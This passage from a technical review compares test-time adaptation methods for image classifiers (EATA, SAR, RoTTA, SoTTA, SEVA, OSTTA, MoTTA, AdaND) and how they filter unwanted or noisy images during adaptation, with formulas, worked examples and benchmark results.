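The usual threshold is $E_0 = 0.4 \ln C$ for $C$ classes, which is 0.92 for ten classes and 2.76 for 1,000. This is lenient enough that, with ten classes, a prediction split evenly between two of them passes, with an entropy of 0.69. With 1,000 classes, even a prediction split evenly among fifteen passes. The weight favours confident predictions, so with ten classes a completely certain prediction counts about 2.5 times as much as one with entropy just below the threshold.

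Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the evidence for the entropy check in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*. They sorted noisy ImageNet-C images by entropy, adapted a ResNet-50 on only those with the highest or lowest entropy, and tested it on all the images. Low-entropy images helped more, and adding images with very high entropy could make the model worse. All of the images belonged to known classes, so the experiment supports using the filter to avoid unreliable predictions but does not show that entropy separates known classes from unknown ones.

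The second check removes redundant images. Its similarity limit $\epsilon$ is 0.4 on the two CIFAR benchmarks and 0.05 on ImageNet-C. The check also limits how far one class can dominate the updates. For example, suppose a ten-class problem uses a limit of 0.4, and the nine classes other than "cat" have equal shares of the moving average. Once the share of "cat" exceeds about 13%, even a completely confident "cat" prediction fails the check, while a confident "dog" prediction still passes.

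Tan and colleagues report that EATA used 29,721 of every 50,000 images for updates on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. It reached an average accuracy of 48.4% without resetting the model, while *Tent* reached 43.1% with a reset before each corruption. On paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects, EATA used only 5,417 of 30,000 images and was still 2.6 points more accurate than *Tent*.

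Filtering accounts for only part of these results, because EATA also penalises changes to parameters that matter for the original task. The penalty for each parameter is the squared distance from its starting value, multiplied by the parameter's importance, which the system estimates once from a few hundred or a few thousand unlabelled, undegraded images. Tan and colleagues propose collecting these images with a detector of unfamiliar inputs.

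SAR keeps the threshold of $0.4 \ln C$ for a different reason. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) adapted a ResNet-50 to images with heavy Gaussian noise, and it ended up assigning every image to the same class. As it did, the gradients suddenly grew and then shrank almost to zero. With milder noise, the gradients stayed in a stable range and the model did not collapse. This suggested that a few images with large gradients caused the collapse.

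Rejecting images with large gradients would be the most direct remedy, but typical gradient size varies with the model and the type of corruption, so no single limit works. Entropy always lies between 0 and $\ln C$, which makes a threshold easier to choose. However, an entropy threshold catches only some of the harmful images, because a prediction can have low entropy and still produce a large gradient. In the two-class example of pedestrians and road signs, the threshold would be $0.4 \ln 2 = 0.28$, which an image meets once the leading class has a probability of about 0.92. At that probability, the gradient with respect to the gap between the two scores is still 0.18, about four-fifths of its maximum.

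To reduce the harm from updates on unwanted images that pass the filter, SAR steers the parameters towards flat regions of the loss, where small parameter changes barely affect the entropy. As a last resort, it restores the source model if a moving average of the entropy becomes very small, because a collapsed model is confident about every image.

Niu and colleagues identified batch normalisation as a major cause of instability, so they designed SAR for networks that normalise each image separately. Gong and colleagues measured SAR's losses on a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation, so those losses are little evidence of how SAR performs on the networks its designers recommend.

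### RoTTA's memory

*Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, by Yuan, Xie and Li, introduces RoTTA, which stores selected images in a small memory and updates the model on those instead of on the latest batch. RoTTA is designed for cameras whose consecutive frames show the same few kinds of object while the weather changes. The paper's tests contained no unwanted images.

The memory holds $N = 64$ images, with an equal quota for each predicted class. Each stored image has a score, and a high score makes it a candidate for removal:

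$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-A/N}} + \frac{H}{\ln C}.$$

Here $A$ is the image's age, the number of images received since it entered the memory, and $H$ is the entropy of its prediction. The age term starts at 0.5 and approaches 1, while the entropy term runs from 0 to 1. If a new image's predicted class has filled its quota, the system compares the new image with the highest-scoring image of that class. If the class is below its quota but the memory is full, the system compares it with the highest-scoring image of the largest class. The new image enters the memory only if its score is lower.

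Suppose the memory is full and a picture of a leaf on the lens arrives, with an entropy at 80% of the maximum. Its score is 1.3. An image that entered 64 images ago with an entropy at 20% of the maximum scores 0.93, so the leaf image is rejected. But the rule has no absolute threshold, so while the memory has room, the leaf image is stored if its predicted class is below quota, whatever its entropy. Gong and colleagues criticise RoTTA for this weakness early in the stream.

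RoTTA also normalises every image with a slowly changing average of the statistics, in which each new estimate from the memory has a weight of 5%. A leaf in the current batch therefore can't distort the normalisation of the other images in the batch. Finally, RoTTA trains a student model to learn from a slowly changing teacher, with less weight on older images.

Yuan and colleagues replaced RoTTA's components one at a time with the usual alternatives. On CIFAR-10-C, error rose from 25.2% for the complete method to 47.1% without the memory, 75.4% without the averaged statistics and 78.2% when plain entropy minimisation replaced the student and teacher. The memory also mattered least on CIFAR-100-C. If the same holds for contaminated streams, RoTTA's small loss in performance from pure noise is probably due more to its averaged statistics and cautious student-teacher updates than to which images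 it keeps in memory.

The slow average lowers accuracy when the appearance of images changes a lot. In tests by Gong and colleagues on a clean stream, RoTTA correctly classified 57.2% of images with altered contrast, while recomputing the statistics from each batch gave 86.9%.

### How SoTTA chooses images and updates the model

On CIFAR-10-C, Gong and colleagues found that the source model was generally less confident about unwanted images than about benign ones, so *SoTTA* uses a confidence threshold. The model also tended to assign unwanted images to a few classes, especially when they were pure noise but not when they were crafted, so *SoTTA* also uses a class-balanced memory.

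The threshold is 0.99 on CIFAR-10-C, 0.66 on CIFAR-100-C and 0.33 on ImageNet-C. The memory holds 64 images, and the system updates the model after every 64 images it receives. Suppose the memory contains ten images that the model labelled "ship" and six for each of the other nine classes, and a photograph of a dog in fog arrives.

1. The model classifies it as "dog" with a confidence of 0.995. The user receives this answer whatever happens to the image afterwards.
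2. Since 0.995 is above 0.99, the image may enter the memory. At 0.97 it would play no further part.
3. "Ship" is the largest class in the memory, so the system deletes a random ship and stores the dog, which leaves nine ships and seven dogs. If the new image had been a ship, it would have replaced a random ship.
4. At the next update, the system computes each layer's mean and variance from the 64 stored images and blends them into a running average, where they count for 20%. As in RoTTA, the latest batch has no direct influence on the statistics.
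5. The system adjusts the scales and shifts using the stored images. The dog remains available for later updates until another image displaces it.

Suppose the model labels an image of random pixels "ship" with a confidence of 0.995. The image enters the memory and may replace a real image of a ship. Once "ship" is the largest class, each further noise image labeled "ship" replaces another image in that class, so the class stops growing. Noise that the model puts into one class can therefore occupy only about a tenth of a balanced memory, but noise spread over many classes could occupy much more.

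Step 5 uses the same flat-region update as SAR, which Gong and colleagues call entropy-sharpness minimisation. Instead of the entropy at the current parameters $\theta$, it reduces the highest entropy within a small distance $\rho$ of them:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\varepsilon\| \le \rho} H(\theta + \varepsilon).$$

Solving this exactly would be slow, so the method approximates it with two gradient calculations. The first finds the direction in which the entropy rises fastest and moves a distance $\rho$ that way. The second computes the gradient at this temporary point, and the system then applies that gradient to the original parameters:

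$$\theta' = \theta + \rho\,\frac{\nabla H(\theta)}{\|\nabla H(\theta)\|}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla H(\theta'),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If the parameters sit in a narrow valley of the loss, the temporary point lies on a steep wall, and its large gradient tends to throw them out. In a broad valley the two gradients are small, and the parameters can stay. A later update from a noise image then changes the loss less.

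Gong and colleagues found that with this update, the gradients from noise images stayed large instead of shrinking, and accuracy on benign images improved over the stream. The value of $\rho$ is 0.05 in the paper's main text but 0.5 in its appendix, so anyone repeating the work has to settle which to use.

### SoTTA's results

These are the same half-contaminated streams on which *Tent* fell to 52.1% when the contamination was pure noise. The figures are accuracies on the known classes of CIFAR-10-C, where the source model scores 57.7%.

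| Method | No unwanted images | Similar unknown classes | Dissimilar unknown classes | Crafted images | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | 82.4 | 63.9 | 56.3 | 70.9 | 36.0 |
| SAR | 78.3 | 72.4 | 73.3 | 56.2 | 58.3 |
| RoTTA | 75.5 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 73.6 |
| *SoTTA* | 82.2 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 84.5 | 80.0 |

*SoTTA* lost only 2.2 points of accuracy when noise was added, and was almost as accurate as EATA on the clean stream. When Gong and colleagues raised the number of noise images from 5,000 to 20,000 and kept the number of benign images at 10,000, *SoTTA*'s accuracy fell from 80.5% to 78.6%, while *Tent*'s fell from 68.1% to 25.0%.

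On ImageNet-C, *SoTTA* scored 39.8% on the clean stream and 39.0% with noise, but only 27.9% with similar unknown classes, about the same as SAR's 27.6%. The 27.9% is an average across corruptions. On pictures with Gaussian noise, impulse noise or altered contrast, *SoTTA* got at most 0.5% right, less than the source model did. The method can therefore fail when the source model performs very badly and the unknown objects resemble the known ones.

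### What the filter contributes

Gong and colleagues also ran *SoTTA* on CIFAR-10-C with some of its components removed. In the table, "confidence" is the 0.99 threshold, "balance" is the rule that evens out the classes in the memory, and "flat" is the flat-region update. Rows without "flat" use ordinary entropy minimisation.

| Components | No unwanted images | Similar unknown | Dissimilar unknown | Crafted | Noise | Average |
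|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 34.9 | 13.6 | 17.6 | 16.9 | 16.8 | 20.0 |
| Balance | 66.4 | 62.1 | 56.5 | 70.0 | 59.5 | 62.9 |
| Confidence + balance | 69.8 | 61.7 | 58.4 | 40.9 | 58.9 | 57.9 |
| Flat | 82.6 | 77.9 | 72.8 | 83.4 | 60.5 | 75.4 |
| Confidence + flat | 82.3 | 80.9 | 74.9 | 83.5 | 68.7 | 78.0 |
| Balance + flat | 82.2 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 84.3 | 77.7 | 79.6 |
| All three | 82.2 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 81.9 |

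Confidence filtering alone averaged 20.0% accuracy, far below the source model, which never adapts. Unwanted images that passed the filter can't be the main reason, because accuracy was only 34.9% when the stream contained none. On that stream, the method did worse than the source model on 13 of the 15 corruptions, including some that the source model handled well. Accuracy fell from 73.2% to 23.5% on images with JPEG compression, and to 10% or 11%, about the level of random guessing, on images with Gaussian noise or altered contrast. The very confident predictions probably fall disproportionately into a few classes, and training on them makes the model predict those classes even more often. Adding the balancing rule, which counters this effect, doubled accuracy on the same stream to 69.8%.

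The complete filter without flat-region updates averaged 57.9% accuracy, almost the same as the source model. *Tent*, which has no filter, averaged 69.5% over the same five streams. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since *Tent* computes its statistics differently and uses each image only once. *SoTTA*'s memory keeps images from one update to the next, so the model may train on the same image many times. *SEVA* (Hu, Hu and Duan, 2025) found that repeated training on the same selected images can make a model collapse, which may partly explain the low accuracy here.

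With flat-region updates in place, the filter raised average accuracy from 75.4% to 81.9% and accuracy with pure noise from 60.5% to 80.0%. Class balance alone raised accuracy with noise to 77.7%, compared with 68.7% for the confidence threshold. For similar unknown classes, the threshold helped more, adding 3.0 points compared with 0.1 for balance. This difference makes sense because the model puts noise images into a few classes but probably spreads unknown objects more evenly over the classes they resemble.

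In a preliminary check, Gong and colleagues found that *SoTTA*'s threshold excluded 99.98% of unwanted images, compared with 33.55% for EATA and SAR. However, the ablation shows that a filter can reject nearly all unwanted images and still leave the model performing worse than it would without adaptation. On these streams, the flat-region update helped more than the filter, but neither was enough on its own against noise.

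### Why crafted images appear to help

*SoTTA* reached 84.5% accuracy when half the stream consisted of crafted images, compared with 82.2% on the clean stream. Gong and colleagues do not explain the increase, but it may come from how they built the test. They copied every benign test image and altered the copies slightly, so the attack also doubled the number of known-class images with the target corruption. A method that resists the alterations therefore has more images to adapt to. The filter is unlikely to be the cause, because accuracy also rose for flat-region updates without any filter, from 82.6% to 83.4%, and for RoTTA, from 75.5% to 78.4%.

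The test also provides little evidence of how *SoTTA* would perform against an attacker who knows how it works. The alterations are designed to raise the error on benign images in the same batch. This hurts methods that compute statistics from that batch, and accuracy with recomputed statistics fell from 78.4% to 55.9%. *SoTTA* takes its statistics from the memory, so it already avoids the weakness that this attack exploits. An informed attacker would look for images that receive a confidence above 0.99, spread their labels over several classes to get past the balancing rule, and use the stored images to do harm.

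The ImageNet-C version was probably very weak as well. It used a single attack step of 1/255, which in such attacks usually means that no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 of the full brightness range. *SoTTA*'s score also rose on ImageNet-C, from 39.8% to 41.1%.

### A score that takes account of which classes compete

Ordinary entropy doesn't depend on which classes share the probability. Suppose the model splits its probability equally between "husky" and "malamute", two similar dog breeds, for one picture, and equally between "husky" and "teapot" for a second. Both pictures have the same entropy, but Hu and colleagues argue that the second is more harmful, because training on it blurs the boundary between very different classes.

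*SEVA* replaces the entropy with a quantity that depends on the distance between the competing classes. It starts from the idea of adding random disturbances to an image's features many times and training on every disturbed copy. Hu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the average entropy of infinitely many such copies, which the system can compute in one go:

$$L(x) = \sum_j \bar{p}_j \log \sum_i \frac{p_i}{p_j}\; e^{\frac{1}{2}(a_j - a_i)\Sigma(a_j - a_i)^\top}.$$

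Here $p$ contains the usual class probabilities and $\bar{p}$ the probabilities after allowing for the disturbances. The vector $a_j$ contains the last layer's weights for class $j$, and $\Sigma$ sets the size of the disturbances. If $\Sigma$ is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary entropy.

When a prediction is split evenly between two classes and $\bar{p}$ is also even, the ordinary entropy is 0.69. If the classes are close and the exponent is 0.1, then $L = \log(1 + e^{0.1}) = 0.74$. If they are far apart and the exponent is 2, then $L = \log(1 + e^{2}) = 2.13$. A threshold between these values would keep an image whose prediction is split between two dog breeds and reject one split between a dog and a teapot.

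*SEVA* uses $L$ both as the filter and as the loss that the update reduces. Its threshold on ImageNet-C is $\ln 1000$, or 6.9, higher than EATA's because $L$ is generally larger than the entropy. Hu and colleagues tested the two uses separately on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with streams that presented the classes in an extremely unbalanced order:

| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
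|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 30.6 | 29.9 |
| Entropy minimisation | 24.6 | 47.6 |
| With the new filter | 39.5 | 54.9 |
| With the new loss | 28.2 | 61.0 |
| With both | 42.1 | 63.4 |

SAR scored 37.2% and 58.1% on these streams. Selection without flat-region updates clearly helped both networks here, so *SoTTA*'s poor result for filtering alone does not always hold. The contrast could be because neither network uses batch normalisation, or because *SEVA* does not keep reusing stored images.

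Hu and colleagues also checked the filter itself, counting an image as reliable if the model had labelled it correctly. On the weather corruptions, *SEVA* scored almost 0.15 higher than SAR on F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that is higher when a filter accepts more of the reliable images and fewer of the others. *SEVA* took 103 seconds to process 50,000 images, compared with 115 for SAR and 76 for *Tent*.

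None of these streams contained unknown objects, noise images or attacks. *SEVA* therefore improves the choice among images of known classes, and its effect on flamingos is untested. A flamingo would have a low score if the model split its probability between two similar birds.

### Hard images and thresholds

A confidence filter tends to discard the images from which the model could learn most. A threshold of 0.99 keeps images that each have little effect on the model, as in the two-class example, and rejects the image of the pedestrian in heavy fog whom the model barely recognises. Filtering can still be justified because many uncertain predictions are wrong and training on them can do harm, as in the experiment on sorted images.

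On a clean stream, the filter lowers *SoTTA*'s average accuracy only slightly, from 82.6% to 82.2%. The loss is larger for some corruptions, such as altered contrast, where accuracy falls from 88.1% to 83.9%.

How much a filter discards depends on a threshold that the operator has to choose without labels. Gong and colleagues found that a low confidence threshold lets in unwanted images and a high one excludes too many benign ones. They chose 0.99 for CIFAR-10-C after comparing accuracies on the same kinds of stream as in their main results. They used lower thresholds on the other benchmarks, which they explain by the larger number of classes, but they give no formula for setting the threshold from the number of classes.

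Entropy thresholds are easier to carry over to other datasets because $0.4 \ln C$ adjusts to the number of classes, $C$, but EATA still needs a different similarity limit on ImageNet-C. Hu and colleagues found that *SEVA* stayed at least two points ahead of the previous best method for thresholds between 0.7 and 1.2 times $\ln 1000$. That range leaves comfortable room for error in setting the threshold, though the benchmark contains only images from known classes.

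A filter could set its confidence threshold without labels by using a rule from CoTTA, another method in the earlier comparison. CoTTA uses a threshold to decide when to average predictions over altered copies of an image, and sets it at the confidence that 95% of the model's predictions on source images exceed. This gives thresholds of 0.92, 0.72 and 0.10 on the three benchmarks, compared with *SoTTA*'s 0.99, 0.66 and 0.33. The rule needs source images, and a threshold that accepts 95% of clear images may reject most foggy ones.

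### When the filter depends on a damaged model

All these filters score inputs with the model they are supposed to protect, so they can become weaker as the damage grows, as happened with the house numbers in the CLIP experiment. In the extreme case, a collapsed model assigns every image to one class with near certainty, and every image passes an entropy threshold. SAR's reset is meant for this situation, but it takes effect only after the collapse.

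Entropy minimisation also makes the score less reliable when the stream contains only known classes. Tan and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. The gap was 2.7 points with recomputed statistics alone and 14.3 with EATA, although EATA was much more accurate. They kept EATA's filter but replaced the entropy loss with one that penalises disagreement between the full network and a randomly thinned version of it. This reduced the gap to 5.7 points and raised accuracy from 48.4% to 49.5%.

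Some parts of these methods are harder to corrupt. *SoTTA*'s balancing rule limits how much of the memory one class can fill, however confident the model is. *SEVA* adjusts only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers, so the distances between classes in its formula stay fixed while the features and probabilities change.

In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that SAR and its successors respond to collapse only at the level of inputs or outputs, without exploring its internal causes. One of these successors, DeYO, selects images by how much the prediction depends on the object's shape. Niu, Chen and colleagues instead tracked the features inside the network. The correlation between feature dimensions fell or stayed level when adaptation went well, and rose sharply and immediately when the model collapsed. Their extension of SAR penalises this correlation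 and any bias of the features towards one class. In one test with unbalanced classes and no resets, it raised accuracy by 21.9 points over SAR. However, the penalties act on the update, and the method still selects images by the adapting model's own entropy.

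## Filters that consult a second model

A filter is less likely to make mistakes if it does not depend entirely on the model that the unwanted images are changing. Several methods therefore also run each image through a second model, which may be a frozen copy of the source model, a slow average of the adapting model, a copy with some channels removed, or a small, separately trained detector. The filter can exclude an image from the update if the two models' predictions differ or the second model's confidence is low.

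A frozen copy cannot pick up errors from the stream, but it has never adapted to fog. A slow average learns about the fog and absorbs some of the errors too. If each update keeps a share $\beta$ of the old average, then after $n$ updates the averaged parameters are

$$\bar\theta_n = \beta^n \theta_0 + (1-\beta)\sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta^{\,n-i}\,\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the source model and $\theta_i$ the adapting model after update $i$. With the usual $\beta$ of 0.999, the source model's share is 37% after 1,000 updates and below 1% after 5,000.

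*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* compares the two kinds of second model, averaged and frozen, when they supply training labels instead of screening images. On one pass through ImageNet-C, the adapting model reached 27.3% accuracy with an averaged teacher and 28.8% with a frozen one. Over twenty passes, it reached 7.9% with the averaged teacher and 31.3% with the frozen one, while the source model reached 18.0%. The frozen teacher still recomputed its normalisation statistics for every batch, so it could adjust to fog to a limited extent. None of these streams contained unknown objects.

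### OSTTA and the "wisdom of crowds"

OSTTA, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2023 after seeing *Tent* collapse in their fifty-round tests, uses a frozen source model. Let $c$ be the class that the source model predicts for an image $x$. The image may contribute to the update only if the adapted model gives that class at least as much probability as the source model does:

$$p^{\text{adapted}}_c(x) \ge p^{\text{source}}_c(x), \qquad c = \arg\max_k\, p^{\text{source}}_k(x).$$

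The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Image | Source model | Adapted model | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in fog | **pedestrian 0.50**, road sign 0.30, car 0.20 | **pedestrian 0.72**, road sign 0.18, car 0.10 | Accept, since 0.72 ≥ 0.50 |
| Flamingo | **road sign 0.60**, pedestrian 0.25, car 0.15 | pedestrian 0.50, **road sign 0.45**, car 0.05 | Reject, since 0.45 < 0.60 |

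A fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 would have rejected both images. OSTTA keeps the pedestrian image because adaptation has raised the model's confidence in that label. But if the source model misclassifies a pedestrian as a road sign and adaptation corrects the error, the probability of "road sign" falls and the filter discards an image that the adapted model now classifies correctly.

The rule builds on the finding that adapting a model with *Tent* gradually lowered its confidence in many of its wrong predictions. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the "wisdom of crowds", meaning that the updates from all the other images can outweigh an image's own. On CIFAR-10-C without unknown objects, after fifty rounds of *Tent*, the change in confidence separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 89.4%, compared with 58.3% for the adapted model's confidence alone.

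This argument doesn't fully explain why confidence would fall. The gradients of wrong predictions agreed less with those of correct ones, but weaker agreement alone would only slow the rise in confidence. The flamingo's "road sign" probability would fall only if the other images lowered it.

The filter can also fail when a batch contains many similar unknown objects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the known-class images in a batch lower a flamingo's "road sign" score by 4 units in total, and that every other flamingo with the same label raises it by 0.5. With five other flamingos, the score falls by 1.5 units and the filter rejects the image. With ten, the score rises by 1 unit and the filter accepts it. The flamingos that pass then raise the scores of later ones.

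Something like this happened in the CLIP experiment by Cao and colleagues, where *Tent* gave most house numbers higher scores than the frozen model did. OSTTA's rule would have accepted most of them, as long as their predicted class had stayed the same. OSTTA also failed in one of Lee and colleagues' own tests, where they added it to SWR, a method that updates all of a network's weights, and ran the combination on CIFAR-10-C with house numbers. After fifty rounds the error was 72.6%, compared with 90.6% without the filter and 10.1% on a clean stream.

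The rule is also weak early in a stream. If the two models normalise images in the same way, they are identical for the first batch, and every image passes. For a similar reason, Cao and colleagues doubted that the rule would select the right images in short-term adaptation. Li and Shelhamer, who reset the model at each new corruption, found that OSTTA's filter rejected only 52.6% of house-number images.

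### What OSTTA achieved

Lee and colleagues measured the error on known-class images when corrupted images of unknown classes made up half of every batch:

| Error (%) | Recomputed statistics only | *Tent*, 50 rounds | *Tent* with OSTTA, 1 round | *Tent* with OSTTA, 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 15.7 | 85.2 | 14.9 | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 42.7 | 85.2 | 39.6 | 42.6 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 63.0 | 99.2 | 63.3 | 63.1 |

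OSTTA prevented the collapse on all three datasets. But after fifty rounds the model was no better than one that recomputes its statistics without changing any parameters. The three-point gain it had shown on CIFAR-100-C after the first round was gone. On clean streams it kept an advantage of 0.4 to 1.0 points.

The filter also made the error much less sensitive to step size. On TinyImageNet-C, across a fiftyfold range of step sizes, the error with the filter stayed between 58.8% and 64.1%, while *Tent*'s ranged from 63.8% to 99.5%.

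For labelling street scenes, Lee and colleagues loosened the rule and accepted any pixel whose confidence had fallen by no more than 0.2. They adapted a model trained on video-game scenes to three collections of real street photographs in turn. *Tent* scored an average overlap of 37.3 out of 100, and OSTTA scored 40.2. The normalisation scheme that both runs shared scored 39.9 without any parameter updates. In the ten-round test with the model trained on German street scenes, OSTTA and that scheme both averaged 44.7 over four targets, while *Tent* fell to 33.1.

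A control run by Lee and colleagues helps explain OSTTA's gain over *Tent*. They used the true labels to remove every pixel of an unknown class from *Tent*'s updates, and the score rose only from 37.3 to 38.9. OSTTA scored higher, presumably because it also left out many pixels of known classes that the model had misclassified.

### Two filters that check each other

A frozen source model tends to reject the images that adaptation is meant to handle. Fog moves a pedestrian's features away from those of the clear-weather pedestrians in the training data, so the source model has low confidence on the image, much as it does on an image from an unknown class, such as a flamingo. In *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction*, Lee, Lee and Lee (2025) measured this effect in UniEnt, a method by Gao and colleagues that sorts images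 with a source model. On CIFAR-100-C mixed with corrupted textures, UniEnt treated more than half of the known-class images as unknown.

They then used the adapting model to sort the images, which worked well for about 300 batches, or three corruptions, before deteriorating. Like UniEnt, their procedure updates the model to be less confident about images classified as unknown objects, rather than just ignoring them. If the model is uncertain about a pedestrian and the image lands in the wrong group, the update makes the model more uncertain, and the filter is more likely to reject the next pedestrian. A slow average of the adapting model was steadier, but it carried over knowledge from earlier corruptions and adjusted late to each new one.

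Primary-Auxiliary Filtering combines the two. The adapting model is the primary filter and the slow average is the auxiliary one. Both compare the entropy of their prediction with EATA's threshold $\tau = 0.4 \ln C$, which is 1.84 for 100 classes. The entropies in this table are invented:

| Entropy, adapting model | Entropy, slow average | What the update does |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | Raises confidence, with weight 2.8 |
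| 1.5 | 2.5 | Raises confidence, with weight 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | Ignores the image |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | Lowers confidence |

The weights in the first two rows are $e^{\tau - H}$, where $H$ is the entropy according to the slow average. The third row contains the correction for images that only the adapting model flags as unfamiliar. Such an image may be a pedestrian in fog, and excluding it stops uncertainty from reinforcing itself. On ImageNet-C with textures, the harmonic mean of accuracy and AUROC fell from 60.8% to 55.5% when Lee, Lee and Lee replaced this strict exclusion with a gradual weight.

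Their second component, Knowledge-Integrated Prediction, concerns the answer that the user receives. The source model is less accurate in fog, but no unknown object has ever influenced it. The system therefore averages the raw scores of the source model, the adapting model and the slow average, with a little more weight on whichever is more confident:

$$z(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} c_i(x)\, z_i(x), \qquad c_i(x) = \frac13 + 0.1\left(\max_k p_{i,k}(x) - \frac13\sum_{j=1}^{3} \max_k p_{j,k}(x)\right).$$

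If the three confidences are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8, the weights are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.34. The weights always stay between 0.27 and 0.40, so the result is close to a plain average. In a test where the corruption changed 60 times, the weighted and plain averages did about equally well at first, and the weighted version later gained up to one percentage point.

An ablation on CIFAR-100-C with corrupted house numbers separates the contributions:

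| Components | Known-class accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Tent*, no filter | 20.8 | 67.7 |
| Adapting model as filter | 26.3 | 83.0 |
| Slow average as filter | 55.8 | 97.1 |
| Both filters | 58.3 | 97.6 |
| Both filters and combined prediction | 62.6 | 97.6 |

The "auxiliary" filter accounts for most of the improvement. Also filtering with the adapting model raised accuracy by 2.5 points, and combining the predictions raised it by another 4.3. Combining the predictions didn't change the AUROC because only the adapting model's score is used to detect unknown objects.

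The results below compare the complete method with the source model and nine adaptation methods on mixed streams without resets. The best earlier accuracy and the best earlier AUROC may come from different methods.

| Accuracy / AUROC (%) | Source model | Best earlier results | Complete method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, house numbers | 81.7 / 77.9 | 85.2 / 92.9 | 87.5 / 97.7 |
| CIFAR-100-C, textures | 53.3 / 62.4 | 59.6 / 74.6 | 62.8 / 94.5 |
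| ImageNet-C, textures | 28.2 / 71.6 | 47.5 / 80.6 | 48.0 / 82.9 |

The gains are large on the small images and modest on ImageNet-C. Across the ten mixtures that Lee, Lee and Lee tested, a rival method scored higher only once, with an accuracy of 64.3% against 63.8%. On CIFAR-10-C, the method's accuracy fell only from 88.9% to 86.5% as the ratio of unwanted house-number images to known-class images rose from 0.25 to 1.75.

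These results may not hold on much longer streams. A full run on the CIFAR sets took about 1,500 batches, after which the source model still made up 22% of the slow average. Results were poor when $\beta$ was below 0.999, which makes the average change faster, and on a much longer stream the source model's share would shrink toward zero even at $\beta = 0.999$.

### Comparing a model with a pruned copy

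Confidence and entropy both come from the prediction, which is unreliable on degraded images. In 2025, Zhou, Tian and colleagues, in *Test-Time Adaptation on Noisy Data via Model-Pruning-Based Filtering*, proposed looking instead at how much an image's features change when part of the network is missing. Their method, MoTTA, makes a copy of the network without the convolutional channels that have the smallest weights. Each image passes through both versions, which produce feature vectors $z$ and $z'$. If $w_i$ is the final layer's weight vector for class $i$, the score is

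$$\text{ODP}(x) = \max_i \left|\angle(z, w_i) - \angle(z', w_i)\right|.$$

MoTTA treats a small score as a sign that an input belongs to a known class. Suppose pruning changes the angle between a foggy pedestrian and the "pedestrian" weights from 60° to 65°, and changes every other angle by less. The score is the largest change, which is 5. If a flamingo's angle to the "road sign" weights goes from 70° to 92°, its score is at least 22. With a threshold of 17, the filter accepts the pedestrian and rejects the flamingo. The filter doesn't use the predicted label, so it can still make the right decision when that label is wrong.

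Zhou and colleagues assume that known objects depend mainly on the strong channels, while unknown ones get more of their features from the weak channels. They support this with measurements rather than a derivation. The scores formed two overlapping peaks on a mix of artistic renditions and sketches of ImageNet objects and photographs of classes outside ImageNet. The two peaks disappeared when they removed individual small weights instead of whole channels, so the signal depends on the pruning method.

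They also counted what each filter let through on the renditions. The two right-hand columns follow from the totals and percentages they report.

| Filter | Images accepted | Known-class share (%) | Known-class images | Unknown-class images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.33 | 43,376 | 44.6 | about 19,300 | about 24,000 |
| Pruning score below 17 | 33,943 | 68.1 | about 23,100 | about 10,800 |
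| Both | 21,059 | 64.2 | about 13,500 | about 7,500 |

The pruning score accepted more known-class images than the confidence threshold did, and fewer than half as many unknown-class images. Adding the confidence threshold to the pruning score lowered the known-class share, although Zhou and colleagues call the combination an improvement.

Yet the threshold helped the model. Across four mixtures of renditions or sketches with unknown objects, the complete method had an average error of 61.4%, compared with 62.4% without the pruning filter and 62.8% without the confidence filter. A plausible reason is that confident predictions are more often right, so a smaller and slightly less pure selection can still give better updates.

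The pruning filter therefore accounts for about one point. MoTTA also keeps the parameters close to their starting values, which contributed 1.2 points, and extends *SoTTA*'s flat-region update with a penalty on steep gradients nearby, which contributed 0.4. On ImageNet-C with unknown objects from the same two collections, MoTTA's error was 53.4% and 54.2%, both about three points below the best competing method.

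The pruned copy shares most of its weights with the full network, so it is not an independent check. Zhou and colleagues counted the accepted images using a fixed source model, but if the model is damaged during adaptation, its pruned copy could inherit the damage.

### A separate detector for vision-language models

Using CLIP, Cao and colleagues separated classifying images from rejecting unwanted ones. In *Tent*, the same parameters determine which class an image belongs to and, through the model's confidence, whether it belongs to any class. An update that makes the model more certain about known objects can therefore also make it more certain about unwanted images, such as house numbers. *Tent* became slightly worse at rejecting unwanted images even when true labels were used to keep all of them out of the updates.

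Their method, AdaND, leaves CLIP frozen and trains only a detector, which consists of a single linear layer on top of CLIP's image features. The detector learns from CLIP's own judgements:

1. CLIP classifies the image, and the system takes the largest class probability as the image's score.
2. The system keeps the scores of the last 512 images and looks for the threshold that splits them into the two tightest groups, which means the smallest sum of the variances within the groups.
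3. An image above the threshold gets the training label "known", and one below it the label "unwanted".
4. After every 128 examples, the system updates the detector on these labels.
5. For the first ten updates, CLIP's score decides which images to reject. After that the detector decides, with a threshold set in the same way.

CLIP then classifies every image the system has accepted. The detector can be more accurate than the labels it learns from, probably because it uses the whole feature vector and because scattered errors in the labels partly cancel out.

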